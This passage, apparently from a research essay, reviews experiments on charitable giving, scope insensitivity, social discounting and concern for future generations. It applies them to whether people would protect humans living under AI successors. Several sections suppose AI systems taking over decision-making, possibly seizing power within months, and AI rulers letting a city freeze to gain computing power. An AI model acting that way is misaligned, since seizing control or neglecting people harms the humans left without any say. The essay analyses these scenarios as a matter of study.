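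For a 2024 replication of Kogut and Ritov, another team recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after applying preset exclusion rules. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and could give some or all of it to either one sick child or eight, depending on the condition, with or without names and photographs. Neither the number of children nor the personal details made any clear difference, and the average offer was around $3 in every condition. Many people offered the full $5, so this limit, which Kogut and Ritov had not imposed, may have hidden some variation.

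The one effect of identity was that participants offered less to children with Russian names and nationality than to American children or to children they knew nothing about. The differences were small, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, but they suggest that people can offer more to an anonymous person than to one identified as an outsider.

Field experiments measure real donations instead of hypothetical ones. *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving* (Lesner and Rasmussen, 2014) tested letters sent to 25,797 people who had already donated to a charity. The letter about one identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations than the letter about statistical victims. Past donors may be unusual, since they have already decided that the cause deserves their money, but they are the people charities most often write to.

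Another field experiment weakens the case that facts reduce giving. In *The effect of effectiveness*, the charity Freedom from Hunger sent letters that all told the story of one beneficiary, and some also included scientific evidence of the programme's impact. The evidence changed neither the average chance of a gift nor its average size, though large past donors reacted differently from others. Adding figures to Rokia's story had cut donations by 40%, but those figures described how many people were starving, and evidence that a programme works is more encouraging to read.

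People may well feel more for an identified person and still give no more. In three experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, seeing a child's picture made people more emotional but didn't make them willing to donate more. In a fourth, participants read either a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer or a description of a hospital's work. Those who read the letter were more moved but were willing to give less.

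*The elusive power of the individual victim* likewise reports no difference in donations, volunteering or policy support between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. It raises the possibility that single victims appeal to less analytical people and statistics to those who want their gift to do the most good, so the two effects could cancel out in the average.

Some recent evidence supports a narrower effect. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people in a bad mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, but people in a good mood showed no such preference. If this holds up, experiments could easily disagree because some put participants in a worse mood than others. But special conditions are easy to find after a general effect has failed, so this finding needs independent replications too.

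*Psychological Mechanisms and Impacts of the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Zhou, 2026) still repeats the older account, calling the effect one of the most influential biases in human decision-making without discussing the failed replications. It cites brain scans that showed more activity in response to identified victims in regions involved in thinking about other people's minds. These scans are reasonably consistent with the null results, since stronger feelings have often failed to produce larger gifts.

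So names and photographs probably make little difference to giving in general. There is less evidence about recipients who haven't been chosen yet. The 2016 meta-analysis excluded Small and Loewenstein's experiments because it didn't classify their recipients as victims, and the two replications varied personal details, not whether the recipients had already been chosen. A person who will be born in 2090 is more like the loser whose number hasn't been drawn than the hungry child without a photograph. The most relevant finding for that person therefore rests on 310 decisions made in Pittsburgh more than twenty years ago, and the later failed replications neither confirm nor refute it.

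### Equal treatment can be mean

Donors can treat known and statistical people alike without treating either well. Someone who gives nothing to Rokia and nothing to Ethiopia shows no identifiable victim effect. In the experiment with the lesson, people became nearly impartial by giving each kind of recipient about $1.30 out of $5. In the 2024 replication, which used hypothetical money, they were impartial at about $3.

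The failed replications therefore remove one reason for pessimism about humans under AI rule, the claim that people can't care about anyone unidentified. But they are not evidence that people would care about those humans. The original experiments are more useful for that, because they recorded what people actually gave to strangers they knew nothing about. In Pittsburgh, 57% of donors gave something to a family the charity had not yet chosen. On the Pennsylvania campus, people gave more than a fifth of their $5 to starving foreigners described only by numbers.

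Even the gaps in those experiments were modest. Statistical or undetermined recipients got 41% of what identified ones got in the first Rokia experiment, 48% in the later one, 62% in the student game and 80% in the Habitat appeal. On the decision-maker view of value, the orphan in the town fared badly only when people cared about the orphan a thousand times less than about each other, and none of these experiments found a gap in total gifts close to that size. But $1.17 for 11 million Ethiopians is a minute amount per person, so the number of people could matter far more than whether they are identified.

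### Whether concentrated risk deserves more

If people do favour identified victims, Small and colleagues object only to the inconsistency. They don't claim that people give too much to Rokia or too little to Ethiopia, since no one can state the correct amount. Schelling didn't think even the inconsistency was irrational. According to Econlib, he observed that communities often spend millions to rescue someone trapped in a mine but refuse to spend $200,000 on a guardrail that would save an average of one life a year. He argued that the money buys different things in the two cases, because running a small risk of dying in a car accident is quite different from abandoning a known person in distress.

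This is a good defence of the community's rationality. The decision-maker view would also recommend paying for the rescues, since a community that cares more about them gets more of what it wants that way. But as a moral justification it is nearly circular, because it counts the drivers' lives for less on the grounds that the community minds their deaths less, without showing that the community *ought* to mind them less.

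A better justification appeals to how risk is distributed. Stefánsson contrasts the trapped miner with 100 others at slight risk and proposes that chances of survival have decreasing marginal value, so going from no chance to some chance matters more than going from a good chance to a slightly better one.

Suppose, for example, that the value of a chance of survival is its square root, and round the reduction in risk for each of the 100 miners up to one percentage point. The rescue raises the trapped miner's chance of survival from 0 to 1, which is worth 1. The safety measures raise each of the other miners' chances from 0.99 to 1, which is worth 1 − √0.99, or about 0.005 per miner and 0.5 for all 100. The rescue is therefore worth about twice as much, although either option saves one life on average.

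The same calculation justifies favouring the trapped miner only up to a point. With square roots, the rescue stops being better once the safety measures would save two lives. A steeper curve would allow a higher ratio, but only an extremely steep one would justify some real cases. Small and Loewenstein think the money sent to Jessica McClure's family could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care.

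Critics can also point out that miners might reject the rule. Imagine a company with 20,000 miners, two of whom get trapped each year. It can afford either to rescue them or to install equipment that would prevent three other deaths. In January, when nobody knows who will be trapped, every miner is better off with the equipment, because it cuts each miner's risk by 3 in 20,000 instead of 2 in 20,000. But once two miners are underground, the square-root rule gives the rescue a value of 2 and the equipment a value of about 1.5. The rule therefore favors the equipment in January and the rescue after the collapse, and a company that always chose the rescue would lose one more miner each year than if it had installed the equipment.

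Someone who favours rescue can reply that the trapped miners are the ones who will die, and that the good odds they had in January are little comfort to them. Someone who favours the equipment can say that the three people it would have saved die too, and that the only difference is that nobody will ever know who they were. I don't see a neutral way to settle this, because it depends on whether a fair policy is one that everybody would accept beforehand or one that can be defended to the person who does worst under it.

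Concentrated risk can't justify the gap in the Habitat experiment in any case. One family would get a house whether or not the charity had already chosen which one. If each of the four families had a one-in-four chance before the choice, those chances would be worth 4 × √0.25 = 2 under the square-root rule, while a single certain house would be worth 1. Donors should then have given more before the charity chose, but they gave less.

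Small and colleagues also mention that although poster children may lead donors to send aid to the wrong places, people might give less overall without them, so everyone could be worse off if donors became consistent. This was a good argument while poster children seemed to raise much more money. If the large field experiment is representative, they may raise no more than an appeal based on statistics, in which case nothing makes up for the misdirected aid.

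The justification from concentrated risk is easy to misapply to humans under AI rule, because people can be unnamed and still face a large risk. In the city that loses its heating to a data centre, each resident may face almost certain death, even if nobody alive in 2026 could name one of them. Under the square-root rule, each resident has the same claim as the trapped miner. The rule would favour the miner only over people whose individual risks were low, such as citizens of a society where AI successors slightly neglected safety and a few more people died each year.

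### From five dollars to a future society

The statistical victims in these experiments were alive when people decided whether to help them. Participants could assume that an established charity would turn their dollars into food or building materials fairly soon. Nobody can assume the same about a gift to people in 2090, especially if those running the economy by then have no obligation to honour it. Even if an experiment found that people treat Rokia and an unnamed Ethiopian identically, those same people might still give nothing to someone who doesn't exist yet.

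The need was also familiar. Hunger, illness and bad housing arouse sympathy in almost anybody, while the humans in the opening case may have plenty to eat and lack only influence. A person can pity a starving child and feel nothing for a comfortable adult whose vote has stopped mattering. These experiments included no one in that adult's position, so they give no evidence of how much people would pay to keep future humans in charge.

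Participants also sacrificed very little. They gave away part of a few dollars or shekels that they had received minutes earlier, usually once and in private. Protecting humans from indifferent AI successors might require higher taxes, more expensive products or years of slower growth, and people would have to keep accepting these sacrifices while others said the danger was exaggerated. A student who gives $1.17 of a $5 windfall to famine relief clearly has some concern for strangers, but this is only weak evidence that the student would vote for a smaller pay rise every year for the sake of people born in 2090.

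## How concern changes with numbers and distance

In a study from the early 1990s, shoppers in Atlanta read about birds dying in oil ponds in the Rocky Mountain states and wrote down what they would pay for a programme to prevent it. Depending on the questionnaire, the programme would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 each time. Economists call this pattern *scope insensitivity*, which means that concern grows much less than in proportion to the number affected. Billions of humans could live under AI rule, so scope insensitivity may affect concern for them more than whether anybody can name them.

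### Birds, wilderness and lives

The bird study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Exxon sponsored it at a time when courts could use such surveys to set damages for oil spills. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, objects that it was a quick survey in shopping malls and that some very large answers distorted the averages. The questionnaires also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, which shoppers could reasonably see as about the same. Another team asked people the same questions and had them think aloud in front of an interviewer. Without the six highest answers, the averages for the three numbers of birds were $38, $45 and $61.

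Carson defends surveys of this kind, and counts more than 30 tests in which separate groups valued different amounts of the same thing. In many of them, people offered significantly more for the larger amount. Carson's test is only whether people offer more, because economic theory doesn't predict how much more they will offer. In one of his examples, people offered about $29 to protect a single wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57, which is less than three times as much money for roughly ten times the land. *Diagnosing insensitivity to scope in contingent valuation*, a later survey about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, had ambiguous results even on Carson's test.

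People seem to treat human lives in a similar way. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of 12 flood projects. On average, they spent £13,175 to save one person in the UK, about £14,900 to save five (£2,972 per life) and about £23,100 to save 32 (£721 per life). For a group of more than 10,000, they spent only £7 per life, partly because of the spending limit, since the full £100,000 would have come to about £9 per life. The limit explains little of the fall up to 32 lives, because only two or three participants reached it in that range.

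The same people read headlines about people in danger while in a brain scanner. Their responses to headlines about Britons weakened as the number at risk grew, but their responses to possible losses of their own lottery credits strengthened as the losses grew. Yet when they imagined being ministers, they had spent more on larger groups. As with identified victims, the strength of people's reactions poorly predicts how much they will pay.

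### Whether a larger group gets less

Some psychologists make a stronger claim, that help can *fall* as the number of people in need rises, which they call *compassion fade*. In an experiment reported in *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014), 107 Swedish students could give away part of 70 kronor after seeing appeals for one, two or eight named children. They gave 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. The total for eight children was about 14% lower than for one, but the amount per child fell from 24.9 kronor to 2.7. Sensors on the students' faces recorded the most activity in the smiling muscles when they looked at a single child.

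How people think of the group may matter too. In another experiment, 131 students donated imaginary money. They gave 31.8 kronor to one child and 20.0 to eight unrelated children, but 32.1 when the appeal showed the same eight children in one photograph and called them a family. This result is only suggestive because each condition had about 26 students.

*Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that larger groups received less help. People expected to feel less good about helping a large group and thought their help would achieve less. Empathy did not differ significantly with group size. If people help less because they expect to achieve less, a convincing plan could lead them to help more.

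Newer and larger tests have found less support for compassion fade. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022), Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues showed 1,177 Americans either one or eight children from Darfur. Participants felt *more* compassion for the eight, and hypothetical donations did not differ significantly between the two groups. The team included Slovic and Västfjäll, who had worked on the Swedish experiments.

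Donors on a real fundraising site don't seem to favour single victims either. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, analysed more than 60,000 appeals on GoFundMe, adjusting for their category and description. Appeals whose photographs showed more people raised no less money, and may have raised more. The number of people in a photograph is a crude measure of how many would benefit, but the GoFundMe data are useful because visitors see many appeals side by side, unlike participants in most experiments. Kogut and Ritov's students also stopped favouring the single child when they had to choose between that child and the group.

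A related claim is that people care less about saving a given number of lives when the disaster is larger. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021) with 4,799 people, who considered cases such as saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 or 4,500 out of 250,000. Two of their five replications found the expected preference for saving the larger proportion, but the other three found the opposite.

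It is therefore doubtful that people generally give less in total to larger groups. There is much better evidence that they don't give proportionally more, though how much more they give depends partly on how they are asked. In an experiment in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, people considered buying Christmas presents for either 20 or 200 poor children. Those asked directly offered about twice as much for 200 children as for 20, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who first said what they would give for either one or five children offered more than three times as much. The money was imaginary and had no upper limit, so a few people who named huge sums strongly affected the averages.

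### Concern that people have to share out

Scope insensitivity changes what the decision-maker view implies about outsiders. In the formula for V, each decision-maker has a fixed amount of concern, aᵢⱼ, for each other person. But if a decision-maker's total concern barely rises as the population grows, aᵢⱼ must shrink.

In the extreme case, everyone has a fixed amount of concern, *c*, for all other people combined, and divides it equally among them. In a town of a million decision-makers, each then gives the orphan a weight of about *c*/1,000,000. Adding this up over the million decision-makers gives these total weights:

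Orphan: *c*

Decision-maker: 1 + *c*

If *c* = 1, people care as much about the rest of the town combined as about themselves, and the orphan has half a decision-maker's weight. If *c* = 0.1, the orphan has an eleventh of a decision-maker's weight. In the earlier version of the town, the two weights were almost equal because small concerns added up to 1,000. That can't happen if each person has only a fixed amount of concern to share, so being a decision-maker is then a large advantage even in a big town.

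The effect is larger when there are few decision-makers and many outsiders. Suppose 1,000 rulers each have *c* = 1 and share it among eight billion powerless humans. Each human then has a weight of about one eight-millionth, while each ruler has a weight of about 1. All the humans together still count as much as all the rulers, so the rulers would have strong reason to adopt a policy that helped everyone. But a city of ten million would count only slightly more than a single ruler, and the rulers might let it freeze to gain a little computing power.

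Real concern probably lies between the two extremes. In the flood exercise, each tenfold increase in the number of lives added roughly £13,800 to what people spent, so the total rose slowly. Scope insensitivity also affects concern for insiders. For groups of more than 10,000 people, average spending per life was £7.04 in the UK and £6.33 abroad, nearly as low for Britons as for foreigners.

### A list of a hundred people

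Psychologists measure how concern changes with closeness by asking people to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, starting with the closest. They then offer each participant a series of imaginary choices between money for themselves and money for someone on the list, such as the tenth person. A participant might take $75 for themselves over $75 for that person, but give that person $75 rather than take $5. The amount at which they switch shows how much the other person's $75 is worth to them.

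Jones and Rachlin found, in *Social Discounting* (2006), that this amount falls steeply at first and then levels off. The formula, as given in *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses*, is

v = V/(1 + kN)

where V is the full value of the reward, v is its value to the chooser when somebody else gets it, N is the other person's place on the list and k measures how quickly concern falls. This fall is called *social discounting*.

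With k = 0.05, the closest person's $75 is worth about $71, or 95% of its full value. The tenth person's is worth $50, the twentieth's $37.50 and the hundredth's $12.50, or about 17%. The formula fits people's choices better than an exponential curve, which would halve the value every 20 places and leave about 3% for the hundredth person. In *Social Discounting under Risk*, the average choices fitted k values of about 0.034 and 0.044, at which the hundredth person's money would keep 23% or 19% of its value. But large rewards in laboratory studies are almost always hypothetical, according to *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* (Locey, Jones and Rachlin, 2011).

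Setting N to eight billion is a bad use of the formula, because the data stop at the hundredth person. With k = 0.05, it would give the last-ranked person a weight of one in 400 million, making their $75 worth about a fifty-thousandth of a cent to the chooser. Nobody can say whether a particular fisherman in Peru is their five-millionth or six-millionth closest person, and someone who will be born in 2090 has no place on the list.

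The prediction also conflicts with what people do. If the family in the Habitat for Humanity appeal were a donor's hundred-thousandth closest acquaintance, the curve predicts that the donor would value giving them a dollar as much as keeping $0.0002, and so would keep the whole $5. Donors gave an average of $2.33 to a family the charity had not yet chosen. The curve alone doesn't explain these gifts, though donors may have given partly to feel generous or to please the experimenters.

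At k = 0.05, the formula gives each distant stranger almost no weight, but strangers together count about ten times as much as the 100 people closest to the chooser. Those 100 people have a combined weight of about 35 times the chooser's own, and all eight billion people have about 396 times. A chooser who followed the formula would therefore give up a dollar to give everyone on Earth a third of a cent. With the exponential curve, the combined weight of all eight billion would be only about 28 times the chooser's own, so two curves that look fairly similar over 100 people give very different totals for humanity as a whole. Scope insensitivity suggests that people don't add up tiny concerns in this way anyway.

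Social discounting may apply less to harm than to money. *Social discounting of pain* reports that participants in several experiments accepted pain to spare an anonymous person they would never meet again. They also paid more to relieve another participant's pain than to relieve similar pain of their own. Someone who would not share a windfall with a stranger might therefore refuse to give one electric shocks for money. This is somewhat reassuring if AI rule causes obvious suffering, but less so if humans only miss out on a share of the wealth.

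### Compatriots and foreigners

Participants playing ministers spent an average of £36,035 on each British project and £31,237 on each foreign one, so foreigners received about 87% as much. The gap is small, but the participants may have been unusually internationalist. Nearly all had voted for Britain to stay in the European Union, and almost half supported the Green Party. In brain scans, regions that Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler associate with feeling for others responded more to news of a death than of a survival, but only when the victims were British.

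Chan and Feldman (2025) also found a preference for one's own group in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, a replication with 1,403 Americans. The difference was about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect.

Governments are far less generous to foreigners than the imaginary ministers were. In 2025, the British government announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3%. The United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, the same year. But aid budgets are a poor measure of how much citizens care, since Americans' concern for foreigners probably did not fall much between January and July.

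Even a stable aid budget is hard to interpret. The economists Wojciech Kopczuk, Joel Slemrod and Shlomo Yitzhaki concluded in a 2005 paper on redistribution between countries that the United States either valued the welfare of foreigners far less than that of Americans or expected much of the money it sent abroad to be wasted.

An observer who sees only a country's aid budget can't tell whether it gives little because it cares little about foreigners or because it expects little of the money to reach them. A country that cares about foreigners should keep giving until another dollar would do no more good abroad than at home, after multiplying the good done abroad by the weight it gives to foreigners. Suppose a country stops giving when one more dollar would do 100 times as much good in the hands of a very poor foreigner as in those of a citizen. If it expects all of that dollar to arrive,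 its implied weight for the foreigner is 1/100. If it expects only a tenth to arrive, the implied weight is 1/10.

Donors dislike waste. Chan and Feldman's participants preferred charities that seemed to waste less, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Donors could easily see a gift to humans under AI rule as wasteful too. A parent in 2026 who thinks an AI government will probably confiscate any trust fund may refuse to set one up, even if they care a great deal about the people it would benefit. The parent might still vote for a law that limits the power of AI systems while humans can enforce it. Low spending on those people would therefore not prove that nobody cares about them.

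### What people would do with much more money

Barnett doubts that people would become more generous if AI made them very rich. He notes that gifts and charity made up only 3.1% of the median American household's spending in 2019, and that most of the rest went on the household itself. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, but Barnett doesn't think it obvious that they give away a larger share of their income. He therefore expects that if developers learn to make AI do what people want, people will mainly use it to consume more themselves.

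Barnett claims that when people's selfish and altruistic wishes conflict, and acting altruistically would require a sacrifice, they usually act selfishly, though he doesn't consider people evil. For example, many people who eat meat say they dislike animal suffering. A richer society might find a painless substitute, but Barnett warns against assuming that technology will always remove the conflict. If AI systems could suffer, and suffering made them more productive, their owners would face the same choice.

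One of Barnett's critics thinks that people will run out of selfish things to buy. The critic expects most spending to go eventually to moral aims, because a person can use only so many houses, but someone who wants to help others can always help more people. Barnett replies that it is unclear whether selfish wants can be satisfied at all. The growth in wealth so far gives little support to the critic's view.

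Another critic argues that the behaviour of the very rich is more relevant, and that they already give large fractions of their wealth to what they claim is altruism. Some of this giving may not be altruistic, such as when a billionaire's foundation pays for an opera house. But if a small group ends up owning most of the economy, the habits of today's billionaires could be a better guide than those of the median household.

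The same critic also argues that a minority of altruists could have far more influence on the future than their share of wealth suggests. Suppose 90% of wealth belongs to people who compete for status by buying beachfront land or the prettiest stars, and 10% belongs to people who want to do as much good as possible with computing power. The first group would bid up the price of beaches and leave computing power cheap, so the second group could buy most of it. This works only if altruists and everyone else want different things, so it would not help a human city that needed the same electricity as the rulers' data centres.

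Even at Barnett's figure of 3.1%, people who own nothing could live well. If a few owners controlled an economy 1,000 times the size of today's and gave away 3.1% of it, their gifts would total 31 times what the world now produces. Split equally among today's eight billion people, that would give each person about 31 times today's average income. Scope insensitivity would not matter much, because owners who would barely miss the money would need to care only slightly about each recipient to give it away.

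This optimistic calculation assumes that the gifts go to strangers and that the owners remain human. The gifts may well go to friends, universities and the owners' home countries instead. Barnett and his critics are mostly discussing how people would use AI that serves them. If AI successors make the decisions, humans can no longer fund anything important through their generosity.

### People with unusually wide concern

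Some people are much more generous than average. Each year a few hundred Americans, roughly one in a million, give a kidney to a stranger. Psychologists call them *non-directed donors* because they don't choose who receives the organ. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* reports a study in which 59 of them completed the social discounting task, as did other people who had made sacrifices or taken risks for others, such as bone marrow donors, aid workers and heroic rescuers.

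These groups tended to have unselfish traits and make unselfish choices, but in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, people who had given a kidney to a stranger reported no more empathy than other people did. Questionnaires may be bad at measuring empathy, since they ask people to compare themselves with an average person whose thoughts and feelings they can't observe. But if the answers are accurate, someone can do a great deal for strangers without being unusually empathetic.

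Caring about distant strangers doesn't seem to require weak loyalty to one's own group. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* reports that extraordinary altruists cared more than other people about preventing harm but valued loyalty to their own group about as much as others did. If that is typical, people may be able to care about humans under AI rule without caring less about their own children.

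Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, usually give money instead of organs. Roughly ten thousand people have pledged at least a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, an organisation associated with the movement. Unlike most donors, many of them try to correct for scope insensitivity. They far outnumber the non-directed kidney donors in any one year, but make up only about one in a million people worldwide.

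A few such people can make a difference to someone whom almost nobody cares about. In the town of a million, one resident who cared about the orphan as much as about themselves would add 1 to the orphan's weight, the same amount as if every resident cared a millionth as much. But that resident would have only one vote in a million on whether to build an orphanage, and could do much more if they owned the building firm.

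## Concern for future people and for people without power

The later AI systems replace human decision-makers, the more the humans living under them would need the concern of strangers. A woman who is thirty today will be in her fifties in 2050. If AI systems run everything by then, she will live under them, so anything she does now to protect people under AI rule is partly self-defence. If the replacement comes in 2120, she has to be willing to protect people she will never meet.

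### How many of them are alive today

If births stay near their 2024 level, about 1.1 billion people who are not yet born will be alive in 2035, and about 3 billion in 2050. This is a rough estimate based on figures in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). Mothers under 18 had 4.7 million babies in 2024, about 3.5% of the world total, which implies about 134 million births a year. Just under 5 million children under five died in 2023, so about 4% of newborns don't reach their fifth birthday.

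According to the Population Institute (2025), the UN's central projection is that the world population will be about 8.5 billion in 2030 and 9.6 billion in 2050, which suggests around 8.8 billion in 2035. People alive today would therefore make up about 88% of humanity in 2035 and just under 70% in 2050.

The share of people in 2100 who are already alive today is easier to estimate from age, since everyone alive now will be at least 73 by then. In 2100, 9.3% of people will be 80 or over, according to Global Issues' *The Profound Rise of the Elderly* (2025), and 24% will be 65 or over, according to Pew Research Center's *5 facts about how the world's population is expected to change* (2025). The share already alive today must lie between the two, and a straight line between them gives about 15%, or 1.5 billion of 10.2 billion people.

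These numbers are based on ordinary lifespans. If AI cured ageing, as Barnett hopes, far more of today's people would be alive in 2100. The UN also revises its projections, and its current figure for 2100 is about 700 million lower than the one it published a decade earlier.

Future people won't all be strangers. Practically everyone born between now and 2035 will be the child of somebody alive today, as will most people born by 2050. But for voters in the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading AI systems, a typical unborn person is both a stranger and a foreigner. Pew expects five countries (the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Tanzania) to contribute more than 60% of population growth by 2100. The United Nations' *World Population Highlights 2026* (2026) projects that 69% of people aged 15 to 24 in 2050 will live in low- and lower-middle-income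 countries, up from 59% in 2025. *Extending WID Population Series* (Gomez-Carrera, Moshrif and colleagues, 2024) projects that people aged 65 or over will make up 46% of East Asia's population in 2100, but only 14% of sub-Saharan Africa's.

### Soon or late

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI could take over most decisions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would prefer having only AI researchers to having the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

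Others read the same evidence more cautiously. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data behind METR's estimate, and that most people who worry about such extreme risks still think they are more likely a few years away than a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity could lose control of its future that year.

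The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave much later dates. It forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR published its estimate.

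All these dates refer to when AI will have certain abilities, not when humans will stop making decisions. Laws, elections and property could keep humans in charge long after AI can do their jobs, or an AI system could seize power within months.

By a rough estimate, if AIs replaced human decision-makers in the early 2030s, about nine in ten of the humans living under them would be people who are alive now. If it happened in 2065, about half would be. So if replacement comes early, selfishness can lead people to do much of what altruism would. Keeping AI systems decent towards humans in general protects other people too, even if those who do it care only about themselves. But some precautions help only the person who takes them, such as buying shares in an AI company in the hope of being among the humans who do well.

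An early date also doesn't help much if AI systems replace human decision-makers permanently. Suppose AI systems take over in 2032 and humans survive. About 85% of the humans living under them in 2100 will be people who aren't born yet, the same share as if the takeover had happened in 2099. A sixty-year-old voter who cares only about herself has reason to want the first few decades to go well, but no reason to care what happens after that.

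### Lives now and lives in a century

The best-known attempt to measure how much people care about future lives is a 1994 study by the economists Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney. They asked about 3,000 American households to choose between two government programmes of equal cost, one of which would save, say, 100 lives now and the other 200 lives in fifty years. They varied the numbers and dates to work out how many future lives people considered as good as one life today. The median respondent considered one life today equivalent to six lives in 25 years, or 45 lives in a century.

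Valuing six lives 25 years from now the same as one life today means discounting future lives by about 7.4% a year. At that rate, 1,296 lives a century from now (6 × 6 × 6 × 6) would equal one today. The actual answer was 45, which implies a rate of only about 3.9% a year. Concern therefore fell steeply over the first few decades and more slowly after that, much as it does with social distance.

Even if people valued one life today as much as 45 future lives, future people would still carry a lot of weight in total. About 8.7 billion of the people alive in 2100 have not been born yet, and at 45 to one they would count for as much as 193 million people today. But given scope insensitivity, few people are likely to do that sum.

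The psychologist Shane Frederick argued in 2003 that the figure of 45 comes largely from how the economists asked the question. When he asked people whether one pollution death next year was worse than one 100 years from now, most called them equally bad. Other ways of asking produced answers ranging from heavy discounting to none. His criticism is convincing, because someone who thought a future life was worth a forty-fifth of a present one should not call the two deaths equally bad.

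People may sincerely believe that everybody counts equally and still put the living first when there is only enough money for one group, so the second answer isn't necessarily the true one. Saying that two deaths are equally bad requires no sacrifice, whereas choosing a programme means letting somebody die.

Many people who chose to save lives now did so partly because they expected society to find another way to save the future victims, which has little to do with caring less about them. That expectation is sensible for pollution, since people in 2090 should have better filters and medicine. It is a much worse reason for neglecting humans under AI rule, who may well have advanced technology but would not decide how it is used. A respondent who discounts future lives only because they trust future people to look after themselves should discount the lives of people under AI rule less.

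### Leaving something for the next group

Surveys like these involve no real sacrifice, but a 2014 experiment in *Nature* by Oliver Hauser, David Rand and two colleagues did. Online participants played for small sums in groups of five, each representing a generation. A group shared a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. Later groups had no way to reward or punish earlier ones.

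When people decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool. Most players took a sustainable amount, but a minority took far more. Suppose three players take a sustainable 10 units each, a fourth takes 15 and the fifth takes 20. The total is 65, so the next group gets nothing.

Groups that voted, however, kept the pool going consistently. In this version, each player proposed an amount, and everybody received the median proposal. The same five people would then take 10 each, 50 in total, and the pool would refill. The vote restrained the greedy players and reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did. But when it bound only some of the group, the remaining players could still ruin the pool.

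This is encouraging because it suggests that a majority with moderate concern can protect future people if it can make rules for everyone else. It is discouraging for AI, though. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and a pause that one large company or country ignores closely resembles the vote that bound only part of the group.

The experiment also made protecting future people easier than it is in reality. The next generation was another small group of online workers, and every participant knew exactly how much restraint would save the pool, whereas nobody knows how much caution today would protect people in 2100.

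### When extinction seems especially bad

In a 2019 paper, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how much people think about future generations, using a thought experiment based on one by the philosopher Derek Parfit. About 2,500 people in Britain and the United States compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers also looked at which step down people considered worse. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, but only the second prevents all future generations from existing.

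In the basic version, only about 23% of participants thought the second step was worse. Most people were apparently thinking about those who would die rather than those who would never be born.

Small changes in the question had large effects. About 44% thought the last step was worse when the victims were zebras, about 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and about 50% when the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. The figure was about 77% when participants learned that the survivors' descendants would live in a world better than today's in every way.

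Many people care about the distant future once somebody points it out, and they care more if they expect it to be good. People who picture a comfortable life under AI rule may want very much for humanity to reach that future, but those who picture several billion humans whose choices don't matter may find it less worth saving, which would be bad for the people who have to live in it. We can't tell from the experiments how large this second effect is, because the survivors in every version still ran their own affairs.

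Participants also judged only how bad human extinction would be, which is a matter of loyalty to the species. They did not say what they would give to make life better for whoever survived.

### People who can give nothing back

People in 2100 can't do anything for people in 2026, and under AI rule they could do little for whoever is in power then. Economists use the *dictator game* to study giving to people who can't give anything back. One player, the dictator, gets some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has to accept the decision. In 2011 Christoph Engel pooled more than 600 versions of the game and found that dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. Roughly 36% of them gave nothing, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave all of it.

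One can turn this into a weight like the *a*ᵢⱼ in the formula for V. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who has twice as much money. A dictator who cares *a* times as much about the stranger as about themselves will then give away the share

*g* = *a*/(1 + *a*)

A gift of 28% implies that *a* is about 0.4. Someone who cared a thousandth as much about the stranger as about themselves would give a tenth of a cent out of each dollar. Taken literally, these results mean that people in the experiments care a great deal about powerless strangers, certainly enough for the orphan in the town to do well.

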